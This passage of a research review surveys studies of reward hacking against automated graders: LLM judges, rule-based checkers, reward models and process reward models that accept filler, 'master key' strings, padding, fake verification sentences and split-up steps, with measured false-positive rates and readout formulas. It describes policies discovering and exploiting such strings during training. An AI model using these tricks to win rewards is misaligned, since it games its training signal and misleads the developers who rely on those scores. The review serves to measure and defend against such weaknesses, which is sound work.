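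The results with written-out reasoning fit much better with the idea that acceptance depends on solving ability. Of the three mathematics sets, all four models tested accepted filler most often on GSM8K and least often on AIME. Within each model family, the larger model accepted more filler than the smaller one on all three sets. The choice of key also made almost no difference on easy problems. LLaMA3-70B's rates on GSM8K ranged only from 96.1% to 97.0% across keys, compared with 63.4% to 89.2% without reasoning.

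Self-solving is a plausible explanation for errors on mathematics when a judge writes out its reasoning, and possibly for Qwen2.5-72B's direct verdicts too. It seems to depend less on model size than the hypothesis suggests, given how badly the 7B model did on GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning. It does not explain the direct verdicts of the LLaMA3 models, or why Qwen2.5-72B accepted half of the filler on NaturalReasoning when it was not given the question. A more direct test would record which questions each judge can solve and compare its FPR on those with its FPR on the rest.

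### Thirteen patterns on mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues used a wider range of filler on 471 problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics training set. They defined 13 types of pattern, most with several wordings, and picked one wording of each type at random for every problem. The types fall into three groups:

- **No content:** single symbols such as "{", and 1,000 random characters.
- **Claims to be correct:** a word such as "Correct", a phrase repeated many times, a claim in another language, an appeal to authority, and a claim followed by an empty explanation.
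- **Verdicts and instructions aimed at the judge:** a ready-made verdict, an order to accept, a fake system message, and verdicts or claims in LaTeX, HTML or look-alike letters.

Most of these patterns are more manipulative than a master key such as a colon, which contains no claim about its own correctness. A fake system message, for example, contains instructions for what the judge should output. However, the researchers had seen a policy discover single symbols and gibberish by itself during training.

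They tested 16 verifiers. The table shows ten of them, with the average over all 13 types.

| Verifier | Average | Single symbols | Worst type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7% | 44.4% | 77.9%, empty explanation |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.8% | 29.7% | 61.6%, empty explanation |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 18.8% | 29.5% | 35.0%, appeal to authority |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.3% | 23.6% | 25.5%, empty explanation |
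| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0% | 18.9% | 37.8%, empty explanation |
| General-Verifier | 7.7% | 5.9% | 28.5%, empty explanation |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | 8.3% | 11.5%, HTML |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.0%, fake system message |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1%, empty explanation |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4%, empty explanation |

The highest rate was 77.9%, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on claims followed by an empty explanation. Models specialized in mathematics were much more vulnerable than general models of the same size, so skill at solving problems did not make them more robust.

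Qwen2.5-72B did far better here than in the master-key tests. Huang and colleagues gave untrained judges the reference and the response but not the question, and their prompt told these judges to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The rate of 1.2% is close to the 2.8% that Zhao and colleagues found on MATH after removing the question, although the two studies used different strings.

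The results are also a separate check on the effect of size. Without the question, the average for the general Qwen2.5 models was 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7% at 7 billion, 2.2% at 14 billion, 2.6% at 32 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion. The average did not rise steeply at the largest sizes, which supports the idea that the steep rise depends on the judge having the question.

Prompts can also change the result in the other direction. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 24.2% of MATH questions, while Lyu and colleagues measured 86% for the same model and string with a different prompt and other mathematics problems. The FPR on filler therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, so a developer who changes the prompt has to test again.

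Huang and colleagues report that training R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B made the model more fragile. Its average rose from 12.3% to 18.8%, but only the trained model's prompt included the question, so some or all of the increase could come from the prompt. The rate for gibberish fell, from 20.8% to 10.6%.

### Why discriminative verifiers held up better

The two xVerify models rejected nearly all the filler, even though they were given the question. Both are discriminative verifiers, which output a verdict without reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why these models resist filler.

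Written reasoning may give filler more opportunity to affect the result. In one example, the reference is 0.3 and the response is a lone "{". R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B writes that the response is a set containing the single element 0.3, argues that this set is equivalent to the number, and accepts the response. The response never mentioned 0.3, so the verifier must have taken it from the reference or worked it out from the question. A verifier that outputs only a verdict cannot build an argument like this.

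The other suggested reason is the training objective. A discriminative verifier learns only to separate correct responses from incorrect ones, which may teach it to ignore superficial features. A model trained to write whole explanations has much more to learn and may pick up unreliable associations between style and correctness.

The researchers did not test these explanations separately, but the master-key results help distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues also asked the general-purpose judges for only a YES or NO, and LLaMA3-70B still accepted 80.6% of the filler, so leaving out the reasoning is not enough to make a judge reject it. Multi-sub RM, which was trained to give only a YES or NO, accepted 1.1%. The trained verifiers that write more than a verdict accepted more filler, averaging 9.7% for General-Verifier and 14.3% for Omni-Judge.

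Training for direct verdicts thus seems to matter more than short output alone. However, the comparison covers only a few models, which also differ in their training data, so the data could explain the result instead.

### Strings found automatically

People chose the strings in the tests so far, so a low rate might only mean that they had not thought of the strings that work. Li and colleagues used an automated search to find short strings that make a judge accept. These strings have perplexities between about 1 and 100, which means that a language model assigns them fairly high probability. Strings from a common gradient-based attack have perplexities of 1 million to 100 million. A policy could plausibly write the strings from Li and colleagues' search, but it would almost never produce the gradient-based ones by chance.

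The researchers tested six general-purpose judges on four test sets. The any-string FPR, which counts a question if any string in the pool produced a false positive on it, was above 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and test set. The exceptions were 69.3% for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and 79.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on Multi-subject RLVR.

The median string worked on 30.3% of the questions, and the top tenth each worked on more than 80.7%. Many strings were therefore effective on their own, but the typical string's success rate was much lower than the any-string rates.

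To measure the effect of formatting marks that separate the parts of a conversation, and of words such as "answer" and "yes", Li and colleagues removed every string that contained them. The any-string FPR of Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4% on strings found with other model families, while that of Qwen3-30B fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Qwen3-30B accepted a single everyday word between 50% and 87% of the time, depending on the test set, and still accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers. A developer could filter out the marks that fool Omni-Judge, but banning ordinary words would be impractical.

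The results for trained verifiers need more caution. Li and colleagues found that the ten master keys together fooled Omni-Judge on only 0.01% of MATH questions, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the blank space alone fooled it on 49.4%. For General-Verifier the figures are 0% and 66.8%. The blank space is one of the ten keys, so the two studies must have run these verifiers differently. One likely cause is that Li and colleagues read the verdict from the first word of output, while General-Verifier normally reasons before giving a verdict. They also found that strings imitating the layout of General-Verifier's own prompt could fool it on 32% of MATH questions, so its rate of less than 4% in their main test is weak evidence of resistance.

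### The same strings after a wrong answer

A policy in training usually writes some solution, so Li and colleagues also ran an append test. They took the reference answer to a different question, put it in a short sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 12", and appended one of their strings. Without the string, the judges accepted at most 2% of these wrong answers. The table compares the any-string FPR in the two tests, averaged over four test sets.

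| Verifier | String replaces the response | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | 6.2% | 0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 5.8% | 0% |

Every judge was fooled less often in the append test than in the replacement test, and most were fooled far less often. A likely reason is that a stated wrong answer, unlike a lone symbol, gives the judge something to compare with the reference. The ranking also changed. Qwen3-30B was fooled on every question in the replacement test but on fewer than a quarter in the append test. Omni-Judge was fooled less often than Qwen3-30B in the replacement test but had by far the highest rate in the append test. The two judges based on Llama models were the most vulnerable to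 appended strings.

The columns are not perfectly comparable because the append test used a smaller pool of 344 to 531 strings for four of the general-purpose judges, which can only lower their any-string rates. Most judges graded only 200 wrong answers, so the 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B has a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 34%. The wrong answers were single sentences, and a longer solution might give the judge more evidence of the mistake or more reason to trust the answer.

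### How often a policy would write the filler

A replacement test can prove that a weakness exists. If a judge accepts a blank space on 57.7% of MATH questions, it can reward a response with no content. The test cannot measure how often a policy would submit such a response, because the tester supplies the filler. Li and colleagues make the same point about their own results, describing replacement as a worst-case diagnostic.

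The two frequencies can differ greatly. Lyu and colleagues collected 174,760 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before training it, and only 19, about one in 9,200, belonged to any of their 14 types of filler. The number of rewards a string receives is proportional to how often the policy writes it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. In a training step with 256 responses, a string that the policy writes once in 10,000 responses and the judge accepts 90% of the time receives a reward about once every 43 steps. A string written once in 100 responses and accepted only 30% of the time receives about three rewards every four steps.

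A policy does not always exploit the string with the highest false positive rate (FPR). Lyu and colleagues made a policy produce filler more often, then trained it against several judges. In the 12 main runs where the policy began to exploit the judge, it started with the highest-FPR string in only six.

The rate of one in 9,200 comes from a single small model on mathematics problems, and it can change during training. Researchers discovered the master keys because a policy had started to submit them. A developer can estimate the missing frequency by sampling the policy's responses before training. Lyu and colleagues found 4,000 samples per set of problems sufficient in their experiments.

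## Filler added to a real solution

Li and colleagues appended their strings to wrong answers, which a verifier should still reject. Other tests keep a correct solution and change only the text around it. The usual error in these tests is to reject the solution or lower its score because of a harmless addition.

The main objection to these tests is that added text is not always filler. An extra sentence can explain a step that the short version skipped, so a verifier may be right to score the longer version higher. This is a concern when a test adds three paragraphs, but not when it adds only a period after the answer.

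### Rule-based checkers and stray punctuation

Xin's audit makes trivial changes to reference answers, keeping their value the same, and shows how often rule-based checkers then reject them. For example, it adds a period or a line break to the LaTeX answer `\frac{1}{2}`, converts it to a decimal, or uses `\dfrac`, which prints the same fraction in a larger size.

The audit covers four configurations. Two are settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library, one that looks for LaTeX and one that looks for plain expressions. The third tidies up both answers and compares them as strings. The fourth tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, so the number of tests varies. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

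| Checker | Tests | Accepted overall | Accepted after whitespace or punctuation changes | Accepted after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 28,570 | 95.2% | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Three-stage checker | 31,266 | 87.3% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 31,266 | 79.9% | 62.8% | 97.2% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 50.0% | 62.0% |

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default Math-Verify setting's wrong rejections, although they made up only half of its tests. Without those tests, it would have been the best of the four. Both Math-Verify settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it with a period at the end.

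In the plain-expression setting, changes to whitespace and punctuation caused 74.1% of the wrong rejections, but they also made up 68% of the tests, so this setting had trouble with most kinds of change. The three-stage checker never rejected a correct answer it could read. Its shortfall came entirely from inputs for which it returned no verdict.

Xin wrote 2,000 of the 4,990 reference answers specially for the audit, to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals. On the answers from existing datasets alone, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the three-stage checker moved slightly ahead of string comparison.

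Adding words around a correct answer caused more rejections than adding punctuation. When "The answer is" preceded a correct answer, string comparison accepted it 48.9% of the time, the default Math-Verify setting 39.6%, and the plain-expression setting 28.2%. Xin does not count these rejections as errors, because a developer may use a separate program to extract the answer first. Without such a program, however, the policy receives no reward for these correct answers. In GRPO, a correct response rejected because of a period gets the same negative adjustment as a wrong response in the same group.

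### Longer versions of correct solutions

A reward model has no reference answer, so a change in wording can shift its score by any amount. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra length alone could make a correct solution score below a wrong one.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each GSM8K problem 100 times. The test uses one correct solution and one wrong solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be two to three times longer with the same answer, bringing its average length to 477 words. Accuracy is the share of problems on which the correct solution scores higher than the wrong one, so guessing would give 50%.

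| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct from wrong solutions of similar length, and did well only when the correct one was much longer. The four newer models all did worse with the verbose version, and AllenAI-Llama-8B fell close to chance. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can overcorrect. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a small example of the same tendency in a reward model based on Qwen3-32B, which scored "Rome" above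 "It is Rome" as an answer to a question about the capital of Italy.

The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and context, so some of the added text may have been useful. Fein and colleagues therefore require only that verbosity not push a correct solution below a wrong one, not that the two versions get equal scores. If the extra explanation was useful, the newer models' lower scores for the verbose versions are even harder to justify.

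Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could have made mistakes while expanding a solution, and a lower reward would then be correct. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests a causally trained reward model on lengthened responses, and its results also depend on the rewriting preserving the content.

#### Removing the length direction

A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, h, and computes its score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged h over the verbose correct solutions and over the concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that should mostly represent length. They then removed this component from every response:

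h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h is the amount of h that lies along p. The model computes the score from h′ and needs no retraining.

| Reward model | Concise, before → after | Verbose, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
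| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

Three of the newer models recovered most of the lost accuracy, and accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa fell to about chance on verbose solutions too, so its earlier success on them came from length, not from recognizing correct work. The recovery does not rule out mistakes in the rewritten solutions, because p captures any average difference between the two versions, including errors.

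Removing the direction raised average accuracy only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, when the five reward models each picked the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems. Even before that, the candidates' scores were only weakly correlated with their length, with an average absolute correlation of 0.076. A large penalty for tripling a solution's length may matter little when the candidates are all of similar length, but it would matter more if training pushed a policy toward much longer or shorter solutions.

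The experiment also shows why a correlation between length and score is a poor substitute for a controlled edit. Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rose with length across the varied responses in the RewardBench2 benchmark (a correlation of 0.267), but the model scored GSM8K solutions lower after they were lengthened. Longer responses in a benchmark may be better responses. A controlled edit removes most of that ambiguity because it keeps the underlying solution the same.

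### Filler expansion and truncation

A judge that picks the longer of two responses may be responding to length or to quality. Soumik (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Judging the Judges* by using two sets of response pairs.

For each of the 50 expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base response (64 words on average) and then an expanded version (178 words on average) that elaborated without adding new facts. The questions covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, creative writing and following instructions. Because the expansion adds no substance, the expected verdict is a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer response minus the share in which it picks the shorter one.

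Each of the 25 truncation pairs contains a complete answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Here the longer response is better, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks it.

| Judge | Expansion bias, basic prompt | Expansion bias, step-by-step reasoning | Truncation accuracy, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
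| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

A judge that always chose the longer response would score 100% on the truncation pairs, so high accuracy on them does not by itself show that a judge recognizes quality. The truncation pairs are most informative about Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which did not favor the longer response in the expansion pairs. Their truncation results rule out a simple preference for short responses as the explanation. For the other three judges, the bias in the expansion pairs is the evidence that length itself had an effect.

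With only 50 expansion pairs, small scores mean little. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could easily be due to chance unless nearly all the other verdicts were ties. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are probably too large to be due to chance.

The prompt also affected length bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict moved GPT-4o's bias from −0.04 to +0.26. A third prompt combined reasoning with a scoring rubric, and each comparison was run in both orders. In this setup all five judges had a positive bias, from +0.14 for Claude to +0.56 for Llama. A judge without length bias under one prompt may therefore show it under another.

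Soumik addresses the objection about useful text by asking for elaboration without new facts, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the supposed expansion was shorter than the base response. Scoring used actual length, so in those pairs a preference for the longer response was a preference for the base response, not for filler. The score therefore measures length bias more directly than it measures a preference for filler. Elaboration can also make an answer easier to follow, even without new facts.

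Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges. Soumik gave them the same content in plain prose and in Markdown with headings, lists and bold type. The bias toward Markdown ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the Markdown version every time. To check whether Markdown was easier to read, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs.

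### Padding on the better answer

The errors a test can detect depend on which answer is padded. A judge that penalizes padding will pick the better answer and look robust if only the worse answer is padded, so this bias shows up only when the better answer is the padded one.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested both placements in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, using 500 pairs of answers to questions from GSM8K, MATH and the science benchmark ScienceQA. Both answers in each pair are correct, but one is clearer and more coherent. The researchers prompted the judges to ignore length.

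The measure of bias for each judge was the share of verdicts that changed after the padding minus the share that changed when the same prompt was sent twice. A judge counted as biased only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this difference was above 5 percentage points.

All five judges from 2026 were biased against padding in the better answer: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, favored padding instead. Three of eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, were also biased when the better answer was padded.

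The change from rewarding padding to penalizing it resembles the difference between DeBERTa and the newer reward models. The evidence of error is weaker here than for a reward model that ranks a wrong solution above a padded correct one. Lukassen and colleagues define the better answer by its clarity, which padding can reduce, so a judge may be right to switch to the other correct answer.

In both of these studies, the judge picks the better of two responses. In RLVR, a judge usually decides whether a single response matches a reference answer, and a judge that prefers a concise solution might still accept the padded version. These results are therefore weak evidence of how often padding would cause a correct solution to fail in RLVR.

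### The same edit on both responses

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses the objection about useful text differently. It takes pairs of good and bad responses from the RewardBench benchmark and, in most tests, edits both in the same way. Putting quotation marks around a response might justify a lower score, but putting them around both should not change which one scores higher. Before and after the edit, the paper measures the share of pairs in which the good response scores higher.

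The benchmark has 28 edits in three groups. Controlled edits use fixed templates, for example to add quotation marks or extra spaces. Naturalistic edits imitate everyday noise such as typos and paraphrases. Targeted edits apply only to mathematics, code or safety questions. Wu and colleagues tested ten publicly available reward models that ranked among the highest on RewardBench. Seven output a score, and three name the better response in text.

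The table shows three of the edits:

- **Empty phrases** appends "and true is true" or "and false is not true" five times.
- **Swapped answer format** applies to mathematics. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it after the heading "# Answer". The edit exchanges the two formats.
- **Unused code** appends the bad program to the good one and the good program to the bad one. The added code comes after a return statement, so it never runs.

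| Reward model | Empty phrases | Swapped answer format | Unused code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 91% → 87% | 93% → 80% | 96% → 47% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% → 87% | 91% → 86% | 96% → 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92% → 85% | 95% → 73% | 93% → 15% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 88% → 82% | 98% → 91% | 86% → 13% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 71% → 83% | 55% → 53% | 70% → 21% |
| InternLM2-20B | 89% → 87% | 94% → 95% | 96% → 39% |
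| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 85% → 79% | 91% → 71% | 80% → 49% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 90% → 89% | 95% → 80% | 97% → 62% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 93% → 92% | 97% → 83% | 99% → 49% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 89% → 89% | 84% → 79% | 98% → 81% |

Meaningless text did little damage. Adding the empty phrases lowered accuracy by at most 7 points, and adding a random Twitter handle or web address lowered it by at most about 2 points. QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy improved.

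Swapping the answer format lowered scores by about 10 points on average and by more than 20 for one of the Skywork models. The models had evidently learned to associate the box with a correct answer, although a model that relied on the format alone would have scored almost 0%.

Adding the unused code lowered accuracy by about 48 points on average. Four models fell well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Each edited response contains both the good and the bad program, and the response with the good program last often scored higher. This suggests that the code at the end strongly influenced the score, even though it could never run.

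Irrelevant text in the prompt could also do more harm than the empty phrases. One edit left both responses unchanged but added a copy of the good response before the question, with an instruction to ignore it. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B fell from 87% to 44%, while Self-taught-evaluator-70B fell only from 92% to 87%.

Most of these tests apply the same kind of edit to both responses, so they cannot show whether a padded response would score higher than a plain one. That comparison matters in training, where a policy may add filler to only some of its responses. Wu and colleagues also found that individual scores could change substantially while the ranking stayed the same.

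### A more sensitive follow-up

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models with ten edits, several of them similar to those in reWordBench. They measured how confidently a model prefers the good response:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of good response − score of bad response))

If the good response leads by 2 points, the confidence is 0.88. If an edit cuts the lead to 1 point, the confidence drops to 0.73 even though the ranking stays the same. The effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses.

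On general chat questions, a meaningless web link after the prompt significantly lowered the confidence of 13 of the 26 models, and a random username lowered it for 12. Both lowered InternLM2-20B's confidence, although a handle or a web address had reduced its accuracy in reWordBench by only about 1 point. The two studies used different questions, but their results are compatible because a model can lose confidence on many pairs while reversing its choice on only a few.

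Expanding the responses into more detailed versions significantly lowered the confidence of only four models, with the largest effect size (0.77) for SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct. For 13 of the others, confidence rose on average. This rise is not necessarily an error, because the added detail may have made some good responses clearly better. Zang and colleagues tested only for drops in confidence, so their results cannot separate harmless increases from a bias toward length.

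Losses were much smaller on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions. The ten edits did not include swapping the formats of correct and wrong final answers, a change that hurt most models in reWordBench. Reward models may therefore handle general rewording of a mathematical solution well but still be misled by a specific feature, such as a boxed answer, that correlated with correctness in their training data.

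## Padding when a solution is scored step by step

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution separately, so padding can change the score of an existing step by making it wordier, or add new steps with their own scores. The effect of the added scores depends on the readout, the rule that combines step scores into one score for the solution. With some readouts, enough padding raises the score of a wrong solution even when the PRM has scored every step fairly.

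### The common readouts

*VersaPRM* (2025) defines three readouts for a solution with k steps, each scored between 0 and 1:

- **Mean:** the sum of the step scores divided by k.
- **Minimum:** the lowest step score.
- **Last step:** the score of step k.

Some developers multiply the step scores instead. The Alibaba team behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM does this by default (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). The team argues that the right way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, a single wrong step makes the solution wrong, and both the minimum and the product reflect that.

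Many PRMs instead learn to forecast whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer. Their developers have a model complete the partial solution several times, and label its latest step by how often the completions reach the right answer. The forecast after the last step therefore already takes the whole solution into account. When PRMs had to pick the best of eight solutions, Zhang's team found that the last step's score worked better for PRMs trained this way. The minimum and the product of all the step scores worked better for PRMs trained on step labels from people or from a judge.

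### What padding does to each readout

Suppose a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, and someone appends m steps with a mean score of u. A PRM scores a step from the question and the text up to that point, so the appended steps leave the earlier scores unchanged. The new mean is

(k × r + m × u) / (k + m)

and subtracting r gives the change:

m × (u − r) / (k + m)

The mean rises whenever the padding scores higher than the average original step. As m grows, the mean approaches u, whatever the original solution scored.

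Appending padding steps can never raise the minimum step score, because the new minimum is the lower of the old minimum and the lowest padding score. The product of the step scores cannot rise either, because each new factor is at most 1. The last-step readout uses only the score of the final padding step.

For example, a solution might have four reasonable steps followed by a mistake, and the five steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Someone then appends five more steps that each score 0.95.

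| Readout | Before padding | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.855 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Last step | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.175 | 0.135 |

The last-step readout rises most in this example, but only because the PRM makes an error. An accurate forecast made after the padding would stay low because of the mistake in the solution. The mean can rise even without a PRM error. If the padding consists of true but useless statements, 0.95 is a fair score for the correctness of each one, and those scores raise the mean.

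A modest rise can be enough when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several solutions. To overtake a rival with a mean of R, the padded solution needs

m > k × (R − r) / (u − R)

provided that u is greater than R. Against a rival at 0.85, the solution in the example needs more than 4.5 padding steps, so five are enough. If both solutions had five steps and received the same padding, their order would stay the same, but the gap between them would shrink by half.

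The mean score can rise without any new text. If the four good steps in the example are each split into two that keep the same score, the mean goes from 0.76 to 0.81, because the mistake is now one step in nine instead of one in five. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained on a step average split their work into too many sub-steps. Summing the scores can also be exploited, and *Stop Summation* (2025) links it to reward hacking in training.

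### Why useless steps score well

Most PRMs learn to find errors, and a redundant step is not an error. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how well PRMs recognize redundancy, using correct solutions to which GPT-4o had added unnecessary steps. On a scale up to 100, people scored 80.2 at finding these steps and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 49.0, close to the average of 50.5 for the open PRMs tested. The same model did much better at finding false statements made with great confidence, scoring 78.5 against 86.1 for people.

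This is a weakness only if the developer wants the score to reflect efficiency, because a PRM meant to measure correctness should not penalize a harmless restatement. A readout causes problems, however, if it counts that restatement as evidence about the rest of the solution.

When Zhang's team built training data for their PRMs, they deleted every step after the first incorrect one because they considered later steps irrelevant. A PRM trained this way has no examples of how to score text after an error, including padding. This matters little if a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, provided that the PRM has already given the error a low score, but if the score is the mean, later steps count as much as earlier ones.

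### Searching for wrong solutions that score higher

Shihab and Afrin searched for edits with a positive exploit gain, meaning that a correct solution becomes wrong but scores higher. The 107 correct solutions in their main audit came from the GSM8K training set. The search combined five types of edit with five sizes:

- a wrong answer followed by a confident conclusion
- sentences that claim to check a wrong answer
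- formal mathematical language around a wrong answer
- a small change to the final number
- repetition of a wrong answer

The search evaluated 45 edits per problem for each readout. The table counts every positive gain as an exploit, however small.

| PRM and problems | Exploits, mean | Exploits, minimum | Largest gain, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, GSM8K | 44 | 1 | 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, MATH-500 | 41 | 19 | 0.232 |
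| RLHFlow PRM, GSM8K | 645 | 675 | 0.005 |

The 44 exploits came from 18 of the 107 problems, because several edits could succeed on the same problem. They raised the score by 0.087 on average. The typical exploit replaced the final answer with a plausible wrong one and added fluent sentences that appeared to verify it. These sentences scored above the solution's average, as the formula requires.

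The solution with the largest gain, 0.294, must have started at 0.706 or lower, although it was correct, because scores cannot exceed 1. Padding cannot add much to a score that is already near 1. The bigger risk is for solutions that the PRM rates as doubtful, and wrong solutions are more likely to be among those. The audit did not directly test padding on wrong solutions because it started only from correct ones.

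Shihab and Afrin then tested whether the padding had to be deceptive. They replaced the five types of edit with mechanical ones, each of which made the answer wrong by adding 2 to the last number. Three of these only damaged the solution, for example by dropping a step. The other two also added padding, either contentless filler or a restatement of the goal. The search found 47 exploits under the mean, all from the two padding edits, so the padding did not have to claim that the answer had been checked.

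The exploits were also easy to find. With the same number of attempts, random edits produced at least one exploit in 12 of the 25 combinations of type and size, compared with 10 for the more elaborate search. A later search on about half of the GSM8K problems found a gain of 0.333, higher than the earlier 0.294.

The tiny gains for the RLHFlow model may reflect an uninformative score more than robustness. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab and colleagues found that an RLHFlow PRM's scores had a correlation of only 0.100 with correctness, compared with 0.434 for Qwen's.

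### Extra steps in the middle of a solution

The *EST-PRM* tests also used the mean, but they left the final answer unchanged and inserted the extra steps between existing ones. A typical insertion restated what the solution had established so far. In a separate test, the researchers began each existing step with a phrase such as "Clearly" or "By definition" instead of adding steps. They had deliberately introduced errors into half of the generated solutions, so the tests cover both correct and wrong ones.

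The table shows the share of solutions whose scores rose by more than 10% of their original value, and the drop in the correlation between score and correctness.

| PRM | Scores raised, extra steps | Scores raised, confident phrases | Correlation drop, extra steps | Correlation drop, confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 13.9% | 0.089 | 0.015 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 8.1% | 0.093 | 0.010 |
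| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 6.5% | 0.128 | 0.011 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 1.9% | 2.8% | −0.059 | 0.002 |

The table omits the results for a Skywork PRM. When two of the same researchers later audited a Skywork model, their software could not read its step scores and returned only zeros, which casts some doubt on the earlier figures.

For the first three models, extra steps did much more damage than confident phrases. When the researchers inserted restatements, the scores from Qwen's model rose by more than 10% for nearly half of the solutions. The formula accounts for the slight fall in Math-Shepherd's average score if that model usually scored the restatements lower than the original steps.

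The formula is only approximate for insertions, because steps after the inserted text may receive new scores. It still explains why Qwen's model was damaged more on GSM8K, where solutions are shorter. Two extra steps make up 40% of a solution that had three steps, but only about 17% of one that had ten.

The content of the extra text can matter too. Neutral filler reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation with correctness by only 0.012, about a tenth of the effect of the restatements. But Shihab and Afrin found that contentless filler was an effective attack on Qwen's model, so padding that barely affects one PRM can work against another.

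### Why the minimum is no cure

Switching from the mean step score to the minimum blocked almost all the exploits on GSM8K. However, the proof that padding cannot raise the minimum applies only to text added after an unchanged solution, and an attacker or a policy can also change the solution itself.

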